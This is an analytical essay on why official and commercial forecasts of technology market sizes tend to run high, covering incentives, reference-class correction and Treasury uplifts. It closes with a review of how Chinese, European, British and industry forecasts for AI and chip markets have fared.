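Errors in timing also cause large errors in forecasts of market size. Among the events in Mullins's sample that happened, forecasts from models missed the date by five years on average and expert forecasts by ten. If a market grows by 30% a year and starts five years late, the forecast is 3.7 times the market's actual size, and if it starts ten years late, about 14 times. A market that starts equally early makes the forecast too low by the same factor. But a technology that never arrives sells nothing, so a forecast of its sales can only be too high. Market forecasts would therefore be biased upwards even if forecasters had nothing to gain from a large number.

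There is some direct evidence that markets are harder to predict. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked up the sales of the "breakthrough technologies" picked by MIT's *Technology Review*. Only four had sales above $10 billion, while eight technologies the magazine had not picked passed that level, three of them with more than $100 billion. Funk blames an emphasis on scientific discovery as the source of new products. The test is somewhat harsh, because a breakthrough can matter without selling much. Funk also had to decide which sales to count for each technology. But the test includes technologies the forecasters missed, which most of the other studies ignore.

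Economic forecasts also had the lowest hit rate in Mullins's sample, but this is weaker evidence because many of them concerned whole economies rather than the sales of one industry.

Some adoption forecasts appear to have been fairly accurate. Kott and Perconti cite the TechCast project, which predicts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. By the project's own assessment, its forecasts with a ten-year horizon were off by an average of one to three years. An adoption level is also easier to define than a sector's revenue, and it doesn't include price.

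Solar power shows that forecasts of technical progress can be right even when forecasts of adoption are far off. The experts in Japan's 1971 survey expected solar cell materials with an efficiency above 20% by 1984, and reviewers later judged that such materials had been developed. Long after these materials existed, the IEA was still projecting far too few solar panels. Solar cells were already known to work by then, and the hard part was predicting how cheap they would become and how many people would install them.

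## Who produces the figures, and what pushes them upward?

Many of the people who produce and repeat forecasts of a technology's sales gain from a large number, and few of them lose much when it turns out to be wrong. The forecasts would lean too high even if nobody gained this way.

### How a figure reaches a national strategy

Suppose a market research firm expects companies worldwide to buy £5 billion of delivery robots in 2035. It also estimates that the robots could earn up to £45 billion in delivery fees that year if every large city allowed them on its pavements. The firm lists the two estimates separately in its paid report, but adds them together in its free press release and announces a market of "up to £50 billion".

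A trade association for robot makers repeats the £50 billion in a briefing for the industry ministry. The minister's speechwriter takes the number from the briefing, and the minister tells a conference that the market "will be worth £50 billion". A year later the ministry publishes a robotics strategy that cites the speech and calculates that winning 5% of the market would bring the country £2.5 billion a year. But the country's factories make robots and don't deliver parcels, so the relevant figure is 5% of robot sales, which is £250 million.

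Even honest editing inflates the figures, because each person in this chain shortens what someone else wrote and cuts the qualifications first. Leaving out "up to" or "if every large city allowed them" never makes the number look smaller.

Figures have lost their qualifications when others repeated them. India's investment agency presented a valuation of fintech companies as the size of the market, British officials left out the best-case assumption behind PwC's drone estimate, and a news report didn't explain what the European Commission's €2,000 billion figure included.

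### What each producer gains or risks

| Producer | What a high figure brings | What a wrong figure costs |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical offices, such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics | Very little | Visible errors, because the office also publishes the outcome |
| Research agencies, such as the US National Science Foundation | A stronger case for research budgets | Little, because the forecast comes due 10 to 15 years later |
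| Promotion agencies, such as Invest India | Attention from investors | Little, unless someone compares old web pages with new ones |
| Contracted consultancies, such as SQW | A satisfied client, who may order more work | Some reputation, if the client also pays for an evaluation |
| Market research firms, such as Lux Research | Press coverage and sales of reports | Some customers, if they check old editions |
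| International bodies, such as the International Energy Agency | Depends on what member governments want | Public criticism, if the forecasts appear every year |

An incentive to produce high figures doesn't prove that anyone acted on it. SQW had a government client and still reported that broadband subsidies would return only £6 per £1 over ten years, though the client published the £20 figure.

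Consultants do seem to feel the pressure, though. In *Forecasting inaccuracies* (2015), Næss, Andersen and colleagues surveyed 92 Scandinavian experts who build traffic models or produce traffic forecasts. About 41% agreed at least partly that forecasters are under pressure to match the visions of their clients or superiors, and 32% disagreed. A member of the Danish parliament told the researchers that modellers must be influenced by knowing that the agencies reading their results will later order new studies.

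*What's Behind Technological Hype?*, an essay published in Issues in Science and Technology around 2019, also points to universities, whose press offices often imply that a product is close when the researchers know it is many years away. It reports that there were five times as many business consultants as in 1970, all with a reason to tell clients that new technology had made their old methods obsolete. The essay is better at explaining who benefits from hype than at judging which technologies deserve it, since its author thought enthusiasts overrated solar power when official forecasters were badly underestimating it.

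### How promises become commitments

Harro van Lente, whose work helped to establish the "sociology of expectations", argued that such a promise turns into a requirement once others accept it. For example, if researchers say that a new fibre could make aircraft lighter, a funder may pay for the work on that basis and then expect a lighter part by a certain date. The promise obliges the researchers to deliver, but it also protects their project from people who would rather spend the money elsewhere. Van Lente's evidence includes a case study of a project at the chemicals company Akzo, where expectations shaped the research agenda and protected the project.

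Joly and Le Renard (2021) similarly describe promises as devices that make a new technology appear necessary or highly desirable. This helps explain the appeal of figures like the $1 trillion market forecast for nanotechnology. Once officials accept that such a market is coming, they see a decision not to fund the field as a decision to be left out.

*The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010) examines companies that sell views of the future. It calls them "promissory organisations", intermediaries that constantly produce claims about the future and so help shape the market they describe. Its evidence is three episodes involving Gartner, the largest analyst firm in information technology.

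In the first, an English council wanted to buy customer-service software from a little-known company and asked Gartner about it. Gartner's analysts had never heard of the company and advised against the purchase. The company replied that Gartner had no category for its product. Another Gartner analyst then met the company and was impressed, but the council still decided not to buy. Gartner's classification thus helped determine which companies could compete.

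The second episode took place at a conference, where a Gartner analyst invited more than 200 people to judge his old predictions. In 1996 he had forecast that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. Few people raised their hands to say this had happened, even though about ten years had passed. He then asked how many campuses now taught a large share of their courses partly online. A few more hands went up, and he said "part of it is coming there" before turning to his next prediction.

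The third concerns the Magic Quadrant, a chart on which Gartner ranks software suppliers. Suppliers fiercely contest their positions, and Gartner defends the rankings. One analyst said up to 17 colleagues might review a controversial document before publication.

Pollock and Williams conclude that analysts are accountable for some claims and hardly at all for others. A ranking produces winners and losers this year, so someone will complain if it is wrong. A prediction about the distant future is meant to provoke, and its failure seems to matter little. Their evidence is three episodes at one firm, found partly by luck, so it can't establish how common this is, and none of the episodes involves a market-size estimate written for a government. But a forecast of sales in fifteen years is much more like the distant prediction than the ranking, because no particular company suffers if it is wrong.

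### Six errors that recur

| Error | How it raises the figure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broad definition | The forecaster counts the full price of every product that contains the technology | The $1 trillion nanotechnology market |
| Steady growth extrapolated | Early growth is fast because the base is small, and later customers are harder to win | Market research that extends today's growth rate for ten years |
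| Gross effects reported as net | The forecaster counts activity that moved from elsewhere or would have happened anyway | Firms that moved to places with subsidised broadband |
| Target quoted as a forecast | Readers take what a government wants for what it expects | The EU's 20% share of advanced chips, when its own forecast was 11.7% of the wider market |
| Date set too early | The forecaster treats a working prototype as the start of large sales | Europe's €100 billion biotechnology market by 2005 |
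| No downside case | The forecaster assumes that everything goes to plan | PwC's best case for drones |

These errors multiply. Suppose a forecaster's definition is three times too broad, growth is 20% a year for ten years instead of the predicted 30%, and 40% of the benefits would have happened without the programme. The forecast is then 3 × 2.2 × 1.7, or about 11 times too high, although no single assumption looks absurd.

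Growth assumptions can also err in the other direction, as the official solar projections did.

NNCTA was a pilot network that advised the US government on critical technologies. Its *National Objectives, Technology Criticality, and Technology Assessment* states that enthusiasts and policy promoters habitually underestimate the obstacles between a demonstration and practical use. It quotes the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought that a major innovation needs a long period of improvement and many complementary inventions before its effects arrive. The studies of hundreds of forecasts found that predicted dates were too early about as often as too late. But they mostly scored whether a technology existed, and sales also depend on complementary inventions.

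Forecasts for public works so often lack a downside case that the World Bank has named this the "EGAP principle", for "everything goes according to plan". When the company behind the Channel Tunnel sold shares in 1987, it told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost twice as much as forecast.

### Honest optimism or strategic inflation?

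The Channel Tunnel example comes from the best-known study of why such forecasts go wrong. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels worth $90 billion. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects. The average overrun was 28% across all projects, 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Estimates had not improved in 70 years.

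Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued from this pattern that the estimates were lies. Honest mistakes, they reasoned, would fall on both sides of the true cost, and merely optimistic forecasters would have learned from 70 years of experience. Promoters, however, have a reason to understate costs, because projects that look cheap win approval. The researchers also relied on earlier interviews by Martin Wachs, in which American planners admitted to having "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. They conceded that they had not conclusively proved that lying was the main cause.

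The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo preferred to explain such errors by optimism bias, and they doubted that experts reliably learn from mistakes. Flyvbjerg (2021) writes in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* that he arranged for Kahneman to interview officials who planned infrastructure around New York. The two men then agreed that both optimism and deliberate distortion contribute. Optimism is nearly always present, and distortion becomes more important as the money and political pressure grow. A consultant told Flyvbjerg that when he asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low, the engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

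Eliasson and Fosgerau's *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013) shows that the same pattern can appear without optimism or lying. Suppose a ministry compares ten technologies that will each sell £5 billion a year. Its forecasts are wrong but unbiased, at £1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 billion. The ministry backs the three with the highest forecasts, which average £8 billion, but they sell only £5 billion each. It never learns that its forecasts for the other seven were, on average, too low.

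They proved that this happens whenever noisy forecasts influence the choice, and that the disappointment grows as the selection gets stricter. They also simulated it with 461 transport projects competing for places in a Swedish investment plan. They treated the official costs and benefits as true, added plausible random errors and picked the 100 projects that then looked best. The chosen projects had large cost overruns and benefit shortfalls, but they were still much better than projects picked at random, so poor forecasts can be useful for comparing projects.

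This is a serious objection to inferring lies from averages, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues did. It probably applies even more to new technologies, whose forecasts are much noisier than those for roads. But Eliasson and Fosgerau themselves accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception.

The Scandinavian survey suggests that forecasters see little outright lying but a good deal of compliance. Only 14% agreed that deliberate manipulation is a main source of inaccuracy, and 42% disagreed. Yet 48% agreed that officials often use forecasts to justify projects they have already decided to build, and 28% blamed unrealistic assumptions that clients had specified. Næss and colleagues point out that people tend to underreport misconduct in their own profession, so 14% may be too low. More than half of respondents thought precise predictions are impossible.

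Osland and Strand (2010), in *The Politics and Institutions of Project Approval*, question whether forecasts influence decisions as much as Flyvbjerg's theory requires. They report that Norwegian politicians often ignore planners' analyses. If that is common, inflating a forecast achieves little and selection can't explain much of the bias, because both depend on decision-makers using the numbers.

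In principle, there is better evidence than averages. A ministry that expects a £50 billion industry should also expect tax revenue from it, so one test is whether the finance ministry's budget forecasts include that revenue. Earlier drafts and internal emails would show whether officials had seen a lower number and rejected it. Researchers could also compare forecasts by the same people when funding is at stake and when it isn't. Flyvbjerg and colleagues noticed that cost overruns were smallest for roads, and that most American highway money goes out by formula, without competition between projects. They called the link between formula funding and smaller overruns speculative, and roads may also have smaller overruns because they are easier to build than railways and tunnels.

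There is little evidence of this kind for the technology forecasts. Mihail Roco kept testing his trillion-dollar forecast in papers for a decade, which suggests that he believed it. Officials who dropped conditions from other people's estimates are harder to excuse, because the documents they quoted included those conditions, but they may simply have been careless.

### Correcting a forecast with past results

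Reference-class forecasting corrects a new forecast by using the results of similar past cases. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) traces the method to Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979. The forecaster chooses a group of similar cases, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and moves the new forecast towards the group's average by an amount that depends on how predictable such outcomes have been.

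Suppose a ministry forecasts that a new kind of battery will sell £10 billion a year in ten years' time. Its analysts find nine earlier ten-year forecasts that also measured yearly sales on a narrow definition, and divide each by its outcome. Eight of the ratios are 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 2, 2.5, 4, 5 and 8. The ninth is undefined because the product sold nothing, but it ranks as the highest, so the median is 2.5. Dividing £10 billion by 2.5 gives a corrected forecast of £4 billion. Without the lowest and highest, the ratios run from 0.8 to 8, which gives a range of £1.25 billion to £12.5 billion.

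Kahneman and Tversky's version uses past sales instead of past errors. If the ministry forecasts £10 billion, similar products sold £2 billion on average after ten years, and the analysts rate predictability at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the corrected forecast is 2 + 0.3 × (10 − 2), or £4.4 billion. With a predictability of 1 the ministry would keep its own forecast, and with 0 it would use the £2 billion average.

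The hard part is choosing the cases. If the ministry argues that its battery has nothing in common with the product that failed or with the forecast that was eight times too high, the median ratio falls to 2 and the corrected forecast rises to £5 billion. Flyvbjerg calls the tendency to see one's own project as more unusual than it is "uniqueness bias". Accepting only very close matches doesn't solve the problem. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) describes the conflict for forecasts of company sales, where a class of very similar firms may be too small to be informative. One method sorts firms by sales into ten groups, plus a separate one for the largest 1%. There are far fewer official forecasts of technology markets, and most have no outcome measured on the same definition.

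*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that reference-class forecasting has proven more accurate than conventional methods, and the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005. The results are mainly for construction, and the people reporting them recommend the method. Technology markets can also change direction. US forecasts of rocket launches were too high for years and then too low, so correcting for the earlier errors would have made the later forecasts worse.

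Forecasters who exaggerate on purpose can also defeat the method. A promoter who knows that officials will divide by 2.5 can multiply by 2.5 first. Flyvbjerg (2003) pointed out in *Delusions of Success* that people who are honestly too optimistic will welcome the correction, while people under pressure to exaggerate have no reason to use it.

### Treasury uplifts, ranges and look-backs

The UK has made a simple version of the method official. The government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* tells project appraisers to adjust their estimates of costs, benefits and duration explicitly, using data from similar projects, and provides standard percentages for those without better data. According to HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, these percentages come from a 2002 study of overruns in past projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald. If the standard percentage for a type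 of building were 20%, an appraiser would raise a cost estimate of £100 million to £120 million.

The percentages cover cost and time but not benefits, although in technology programmes benefits need the correction more. The British broadband programme cost less than planned, and nearly all of the error in its £20 return was in the benefits. Appraisers may also adjust for the unique characteristics of their project, which is reasonable but can reintroduce optimism. As Eliasson and Fosgerau note, applying one percentage to every project doesn't change which projects are chosen, and it only improves the estimate of their total cost.

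The rules may not apply to market sizes at all. The UK government's *Green Book (2026)* defines appraisal as assessing the costs, benefits and risks of different options for achieving government objectives. A claim in a speech about how big an industry will become isn't such an option, so presumably nobody has to adjust it.

NNCTA recommends that technology forecasts always include a range of uncertainty. A range helps only if it reflects past errors and is narrow enough to use. SQW's range for the broadband return was far above the outcome, and the US aviation regulator's range for commercial drones was too wide to be of much use to planners. If a producer publishes many 90% ranges, about nine in ten should contain the outcome, and anyone can check whether they do.

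Agencies can compare their old forecasts with what happened, as the US Energy Information Administration and Bureau of Labor Statistics already do. These look-backs make errors visible even where they don't make forecasts more accurate. A ministry could do the same by stating the definition, data source and review date when it publishes a figure, and by printing the producer's track record beside the next one.

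*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends strict audits and criminal penalties for purposely misleading forecasts. Audits seem sensible, but prosecutors would have to prove intent, which researchers have struggled to do even with interviews and decades of data. The threat of prosecution might also discourage honest forecasters from publishing anything checkable.

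### Can a high figure make itself true?

One reasonable defence of high figures is that they attract the money and people a technology needs. Beckert (2021) calls organisations' imagined futures an "engine" of economic change because they influence investors, regulators and customers. Nerlich (2017) quotes van Lente and his colleagues, who consider expectations "performative" because they attract allies and create obligations. If a cautious forecast left a useful technology without funding, its accuracy would not make up for the loss.

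The standard example of a forecast that influenced its own outcome is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction in the 1960s that chips would keep growing more complex at a steady rate. Van Lente described it as a self-fulfilling prophecy, since chipmakers believed it, invested accordingly and so kept it true. But chipmakers could make the prediction true themselves and check their progress every year, whereas a ministry that announces the size of a world market controls very little of it. Pollock and Williams also warn against concluding that any vision will come true if enough trusted people repeat it.

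Governments gave nanotechnology large sums partly because of the trillion-dollar forecast, but the market for its most hyped materials, graphene and carbon nanotubes, is far less than $5 billion, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Solar power grew enormously while the leading official projections showed it staying flat. Neither case shows what would have happened with a different forecast, but solar's success didn't depend on a high one.

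Money spent because of an inflated figure is also unavailable for other uses. Flyvbjerg and colleagues make this point about the "noble lie", in which planners understate costs to save taxpayers money. The false number can lead to a worse project being chosen over a better one. The same can happen when a ministry chooses between technologies. A government that wants to encourage investors can announce an ambitious target and publish its actual forecast next to it. The European Commission had both a target and a forecast for its chip industry.

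## How have official forecasts for AI done so far?

Governments began publishing targets and forecasts for the economic value of artificial intelligence (AI) around 2017. Most are for 2030 or later, so only a few can be checked so far, and those have included figures that were too low and too high. China's AI industry far exceeded its government's target for 2025. Europe's "data economy" almost certainly fell short of what the European Commission had suggested for 2020.

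### China's 2017 targets

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the "core" AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. Related industries were to exceed 1 trillion, 5 trillion and 10 trillion yuan in the same years.

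These are minimum targets, so beating one doesn't mean a forecast was wrong, but they do show what Chinese planners considered ambitious. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) pointed out that the plan gave no starting value. Caixin used an estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for 2017 from iiMedia Research, a Chinese market research company. From that base, the core industry had to grow about tenfold in three years, or 115% a year, to meet the 2020 target. After 2020, the targets required growth of only about 20% a year.

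China's core AI industry reached more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to the industry minister, Li Lecheng, quoted in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target, and it passes the 2030 target five years early. Xinhua, the state news agency, wrote that the industry "was valued at" this amount, but the headline calls it the industry's scale, so it almost certainly means yearly sales, not a valuation.

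Whether China met its 2020 target depends on who counted. *2021年中国人工智能产业研究报告（Ⅳ）* (2022), by iResearch, another market research company, puts the core industry at 158.5 billion yuan that year, just over the target. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, counted 303.1 billion yuan for the AI industry, about twice the target, as Xinhua reported in January 2021. iiMedia Research used a much narrower measure. Its *2020年中国新基建时代人工智能产业发展报告* gives just over 51 billion yuan for 2019, when iResearch counted 115.7 billion. If iiMedia's total had kept growing at its 2017–2019 pace, it would have reached about 93 billion yuan in 2020, well below the target.

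| Year | Target for core industry | Later count | Target for related industries | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion yuan | 158.5 billion (iResearch) or 303.1 billion (CAICT) | Over 1 trillion yuan | 569 billion (iResearch) |
| 2025 | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1.2 trillion (industry minister) | Over 5 trillion yuan | – |
| 2030 | Over 1 trillion yuan | Passed in 2025 | Over 10 trillion yuan | – |

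It is unclear whether China met its 2020 target for AI-related industries. The target was 1.8 times iResearch's count, which would be a signed log error of +0.56 if the target had been a forecast. But iResearch counted only the hardware and software that customers bought along with AI products to make them work. The State Council may have meant something much wider, such as the output of factories that use AI. In that case nobody has measured the outcome, and China could have met the target easily.

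The minister's figure of 1.2 trillion yuan probably continues CAICT's series, since his ministry runs CAICT. If so, the industry grew by about 32% a year from 2020 to 2025. The 2025 target would then have been unambitious by the start of that period, because growth of less than 6% a year from CAICT's 2020 total would have met it.

### Forecasts that matched the targets

Private forecasters made real predictions for the same years, which can be scored. In January 2022 iResearch forecast a core industry worth 486.9 billion yuan in 2025. A year earlier it had expected just over 450 billion, according to Xinhua. Compared directly with the minister's 1.2 trillion, the 2022 forecast was 60% too low, a signed log error of −0.90.

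Much of that gap may come from a difference in definitions. iResearch's count for 2020 was about half of CAICT's. If the same proportion held in 2025, the minister's 1.2 trillion yuan would be about 630 billion on iResearch's definition, and the forecast would have been 22% too low, an error of −0.25. The true error is somewhere between that and the error measured against the minister's figure, and the forecast was too low in either case.

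iResearch's report also shows what its analysts missed. They expected computer vision, the technology behind face recognition, to remain the largest part of the market, and they were doubtful about large models, the type of system behind today's chatbots. Large models cost too much to train, they wrote, and small ones could already meet many customers' needs. OpenAI released ChatGPT ten months later.

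iiMedia's forecasts are suspicious for another reason. iiMedia Research's *2020中国人工智能产业白皮书* puts the core industry at over 400 billion yuan in 2025, and the company expected over 1 trillion in 2030. Both figures are identical to the State Council's targets. iiMedia may have reached them independently, but it is far more likely that its analysts started from the plan. The usual route runs from a market research firm to a ministry. Here the number seems to have gone the other way, and an official who then cited iiMedia as support for the target would be citing the government's own plan.

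The iResearch report also puts AI's benefit to the Chinese economy in 2021 at nearly 1.76 trillion yuan, almost nine times the sales of the core industry. iResearch assumed that AI would cut waste and expand capacity by an amount worth 1.6% of output, and multiplied this by a GDP of 110 trillion yuan. The whole estimate depends on that assumption.

### Europe's data economy and Britain's AI dividend

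The European Commission's nearest equivalent is a series on the "data economy", which counts both sales of data products and their effects on other industries. In its 2017 paper *Building a European Data Economy*, the Commission valued the data economy at €272 billion in 2015 and wrote that it could reach €643 billion by 2020 if governments adopted favourable policies in time. The market research firm IDC led the study behind these figures.

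The Commission's 2020 data strategy valued the EU data economy at €301 billion in 2018 and forecast €829 billion for 2025, which implies growth of about 16% a year. These figures leave out the UK. If the UK had added another quarter, the 2018 total would have been about €375 billion, and growth of 16% a year would have brought it to about €500 billion in 2020. The Commission's 2017 forecast for 2020 was €643 billion, roughly 1.3 times that estimate, and reaching it would have taken growth of about 30% a year from 2018. The error is probably larger, because 2020 was the first year of the pandemic. In the Commission's defence, its 2017 forecast was conditional on policy.

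The €829 billion forecast was for 2025. Testing it fairly requires the same study's total for the same 27 countries, including its estimates of indirect effects, because national statistics offices don't measure those.

The target years of Britain's early AI forecasts have not arrived yet. In a 2017 review for the UK government, the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti cited an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that AI could add £630 billion to the economy by 2035, raising annual growth in gross value added from 2.5% to 3.9%. PwC estimated the same year that AI could make UK GDP up to 10.3% higher in 2030, a gain of £232 billion.

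Neither forecast can be checked directly, because both estimate the difference between the economy with AI and an economy without it. British growth since 2017 has averaged well under the 2.5% a year assumed in Accenture's baseline, partly because of the pandemic. This doesn't disprove Accenture's estimate of what AI adds, but the economy of 2035 will probably be much smaller than Accenture projected, even if AI adds the £630 billion.

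### Forecasts for chips that were too low

The clearest underestimates concern the hardware that AI runs on. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026), written for the research firm Creative Strategies, reviews forecasts from 2022 to 2024 by the firm and other companies. These are commercial forecasts, but ministries use forecasts of this kind. Bajarin makes clear, as such reviews often don't, that a newer forecast shows only that expectations have changed, and that an outcome is needed to show the old forecast was wrong.

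Sorted by that rule, the list of proven errors is fairly short and the errors are modest.

| Forecast | Figure | Outcome | Forecast ÷ outcome | Signed log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World chip sales in 2024, made in January 2024 | $645 billion | $630.5 billion | 1.02 | +0.02 |
| World chip sales in 2025, made in January 2024 | $718 billion | $795.6 billion | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Memory chip sales in 2024, made in late 2023 | About $130 billion | $165 billion | 0.79 | −0.24 |

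The largest misses are in forecasts for years that haven't ended yet. In June 2023 one forecaster expected sales of AI computing chips to reach $125 billion in 2027. Nvidia, the largest supplier, sold $75.2 billion of data centre products in a single quarter in early 2026. That figure includes networking and complete systems, so it isn't the same category. But four such quarters would come to about $300 billion for one company, and the 2027 forecast will almost certainly be less than half of actual sales. Bajarin now expects $720 billion in one part of the review and $770 billion in another, and both could also be wrong.

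He says this happened because forecasters treated training as the whole market. They multiplied the number of large models they expected companies to build by the number of chips each would need. They underestimated how much computing people would use to run the finished models, especially for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. They also treated networking, memory and power supply as secondary to the processor, although customers had to buy them all together.

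Higher prices can also push a market's revenue far above forecast, even if the number of chips sold is close to what was expected. Creative Strategies estimates that between 2025 and 2028 the number of chips sold will rise by 25–30% and their average price by nearly 185%. Revenue would then grow by about 260%, with price accounting for roughly four-fifths of the growth on a log scale. Total revenue is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power exists.

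Forecasts of how quickly businesses would use AI, by contrast, were too high. In one survey, chief technology officers expected nearly universal use by the end of 2024. Later surveys of chief information officers found AI in production at 30% of companies that year and 39% in 2025. The surveys asked different people different questions, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Bajarin attributes it to forecasters treating a company with one live use of AI as though it had reorganised its work around the technology. Spending forecasts were more accurate. In 2023, one firm forecast about $150 billion of spending on generative AI software within three years. Its newer estimate for 2026 is $175–200 billion, though that figure also includes services and computing.

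Creative Strategies' review is useful but limited evidence. The company sells market research, and it ends the review by asking whether even its present forecasts are too low. It doesn't name most of the outside forecasters, so readers can't look up the original forecasts. The review also covers the years just before a boom, and a review of forecasts made just before a slump would presumably find that they were too high.

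### What the current figures measure

Current figures for AI measure at least five different things: what AI companies sell, what companies invest, what investors think the firms are worth, how much the boom adds to GDP, and whether AI makes workers more productive.

| Quantity | Latest figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI | About $50 billion | September 2026 |
| US investment in data centres and the equipment inside them | About $840 billion a year | 2026 |
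| Valuation of OpenAI | $852 billion | March 2026 |
| Effect of the data centre boom on US GDP | +0.3%, or roughly $100 billion a year | Third quarter of 2026 |
| US productivity growth, adjusted for how hard people and machines work | 0.07% | Year to early 2026 |

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion, but in October the figure turned out to be $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traced the difference to sales through partners. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because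 investors wanted to compare the two companies.

Both methods comply with US accounting rules, and OpenAI's customers paid the same amount either way, but the choice of method raises the figure by 40%. It had already distorted comparisons a month earlier, when Anthropic expected its annualized revenue to exceed $65 billion during the year and OpenAI expected to pass $40 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Documents that OpenAI gave its backers showed a total of close to $50 billion at the end of September, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

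The term "annualized" is a second source of confusion. It means that someone has projected recent sales over a full year. A hypothetical company whose sales grow by 10% a month and reached £1 million last month has annualized revenue of £12 million, but it sold only about £7.5 million in the past twelve months. The faster a company grows, the further its annualized revenue exceeds its sales over the past year. A government that compares annualized AI revenue with another industry's yearly turnover is therefore comparing a projection with actual sales.

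A March 2026 funding round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, about 34 times its annualized revenue that spring, which was $25 billion according to The Next Web. That price makes sense only if investors expect much higher revenue later. OpenAI's target is $280 billion in 2030, which from that base means growth of about 83% a year. In April, Semafor's *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had missed its own targets for revenue and adoption. Its annualized revenue still roughly doubled by the end of September, faster growth than almost any outsider would have forecast.

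The $840 billion of investment is about 2.5% of US GDP, already a larger share than in the telecoms and fibre boom of the late 1990s. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) summarises a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that data centres could need 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032. Anyone can check that projection against the national accounts each year. But investment is a cost that reflects how much companies expect to earn from AI, which is itself a forecast.

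Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has made American GDP only about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been.

Furman compared two simulated economies using FRB/US, a 284-equation model that Federal Reserve staff have relied on since 1996. He first found that, by the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment was above its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP. He then assumed that the US imports 75% of this extra spending, including about 90% of the computers but only 10% of the construction. If an American company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, investment rises by $100 and net exports fall by $100, so GDP doesn't change. Subtracting imports reduces the 1.3% to about 0.3%.

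The model also includes knock-on effects. Builders spend their wages, which raises GDP, and the Federal Reserve raises interest rates with the economy already near full employment, which holds back housing. In Furman's simulation these mostly cancel out. Adding the rise in AI share prices, which makes shareholders spend more, brings the total effect to about 0.6%. Rises and falls have almost symmetrical effects in the model, so if the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, it would predict a loss of about half a percentage point of growth in the following year. Furman himself asks whether that prediction is correct.

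Furman describes these estimates as only the results of one model. Based on the trade data, the import share could be higher than 75%, which would make the effect smaller. His estimates also leave out any productivity gains from using AI. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) reached a similar conclusion about imports by a different method, using the US national accounts for the first three quarters of 2025. They found that AI investment gave demand an outsized boost but contributed less to GDP growth once they allowed for imported hardware.

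A year earlier, Furman had made a calculation that seems to contradict this one. He found that without investment in information processing equipment and software, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported this as growth driven almost entirely by data centres. The two figures are compatible because they use different methods. The 2025 calculation subtracts the investment but not the imports that came with it, and assumes that nothing would have replaced the spending. The 2026 calculation allows for the lower interest rates, additional housing and fewer imported servers that would have followed without the investment. People will quote whichever figure supports their argument, but the later method is better suited to the question.

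**Productivity.** Most government forecasts for AI depend on productivity, which has moved the least. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that AI's effects on productivity and jobs appear small so far. It says the recent rise in US productivity growth probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. Measured productivity grew about 2.5% in the year to early 2026. But CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that adjusts for capital and for people and machines working harder, and that grew by 0.07%. AI may still raise productivity, since most companies in the Fed paper use it lightly or not at all, and earlier technologies also took years to show up in the statistics. So no forecast of AI's productivity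 gains has had a serious test yet.

### The newest official figures

| Body | Forecast | What it measures | Who produced it | First full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's planning commission | Over 10 trillion yuan by 2030 | "AI-related industries" | The commission, matching the 2017 target | 2031 |
| CCID, an institute of China's industry ministry | 12.6 trillion yuan by 2030 and 29.6 trillion by 2035 | Revenue of "core industries for smart economy" | The institute itself | 2031 and 2036 |
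| UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) | $4.8 trillion by 2033 | World AI market | Market research companies | 2034 |
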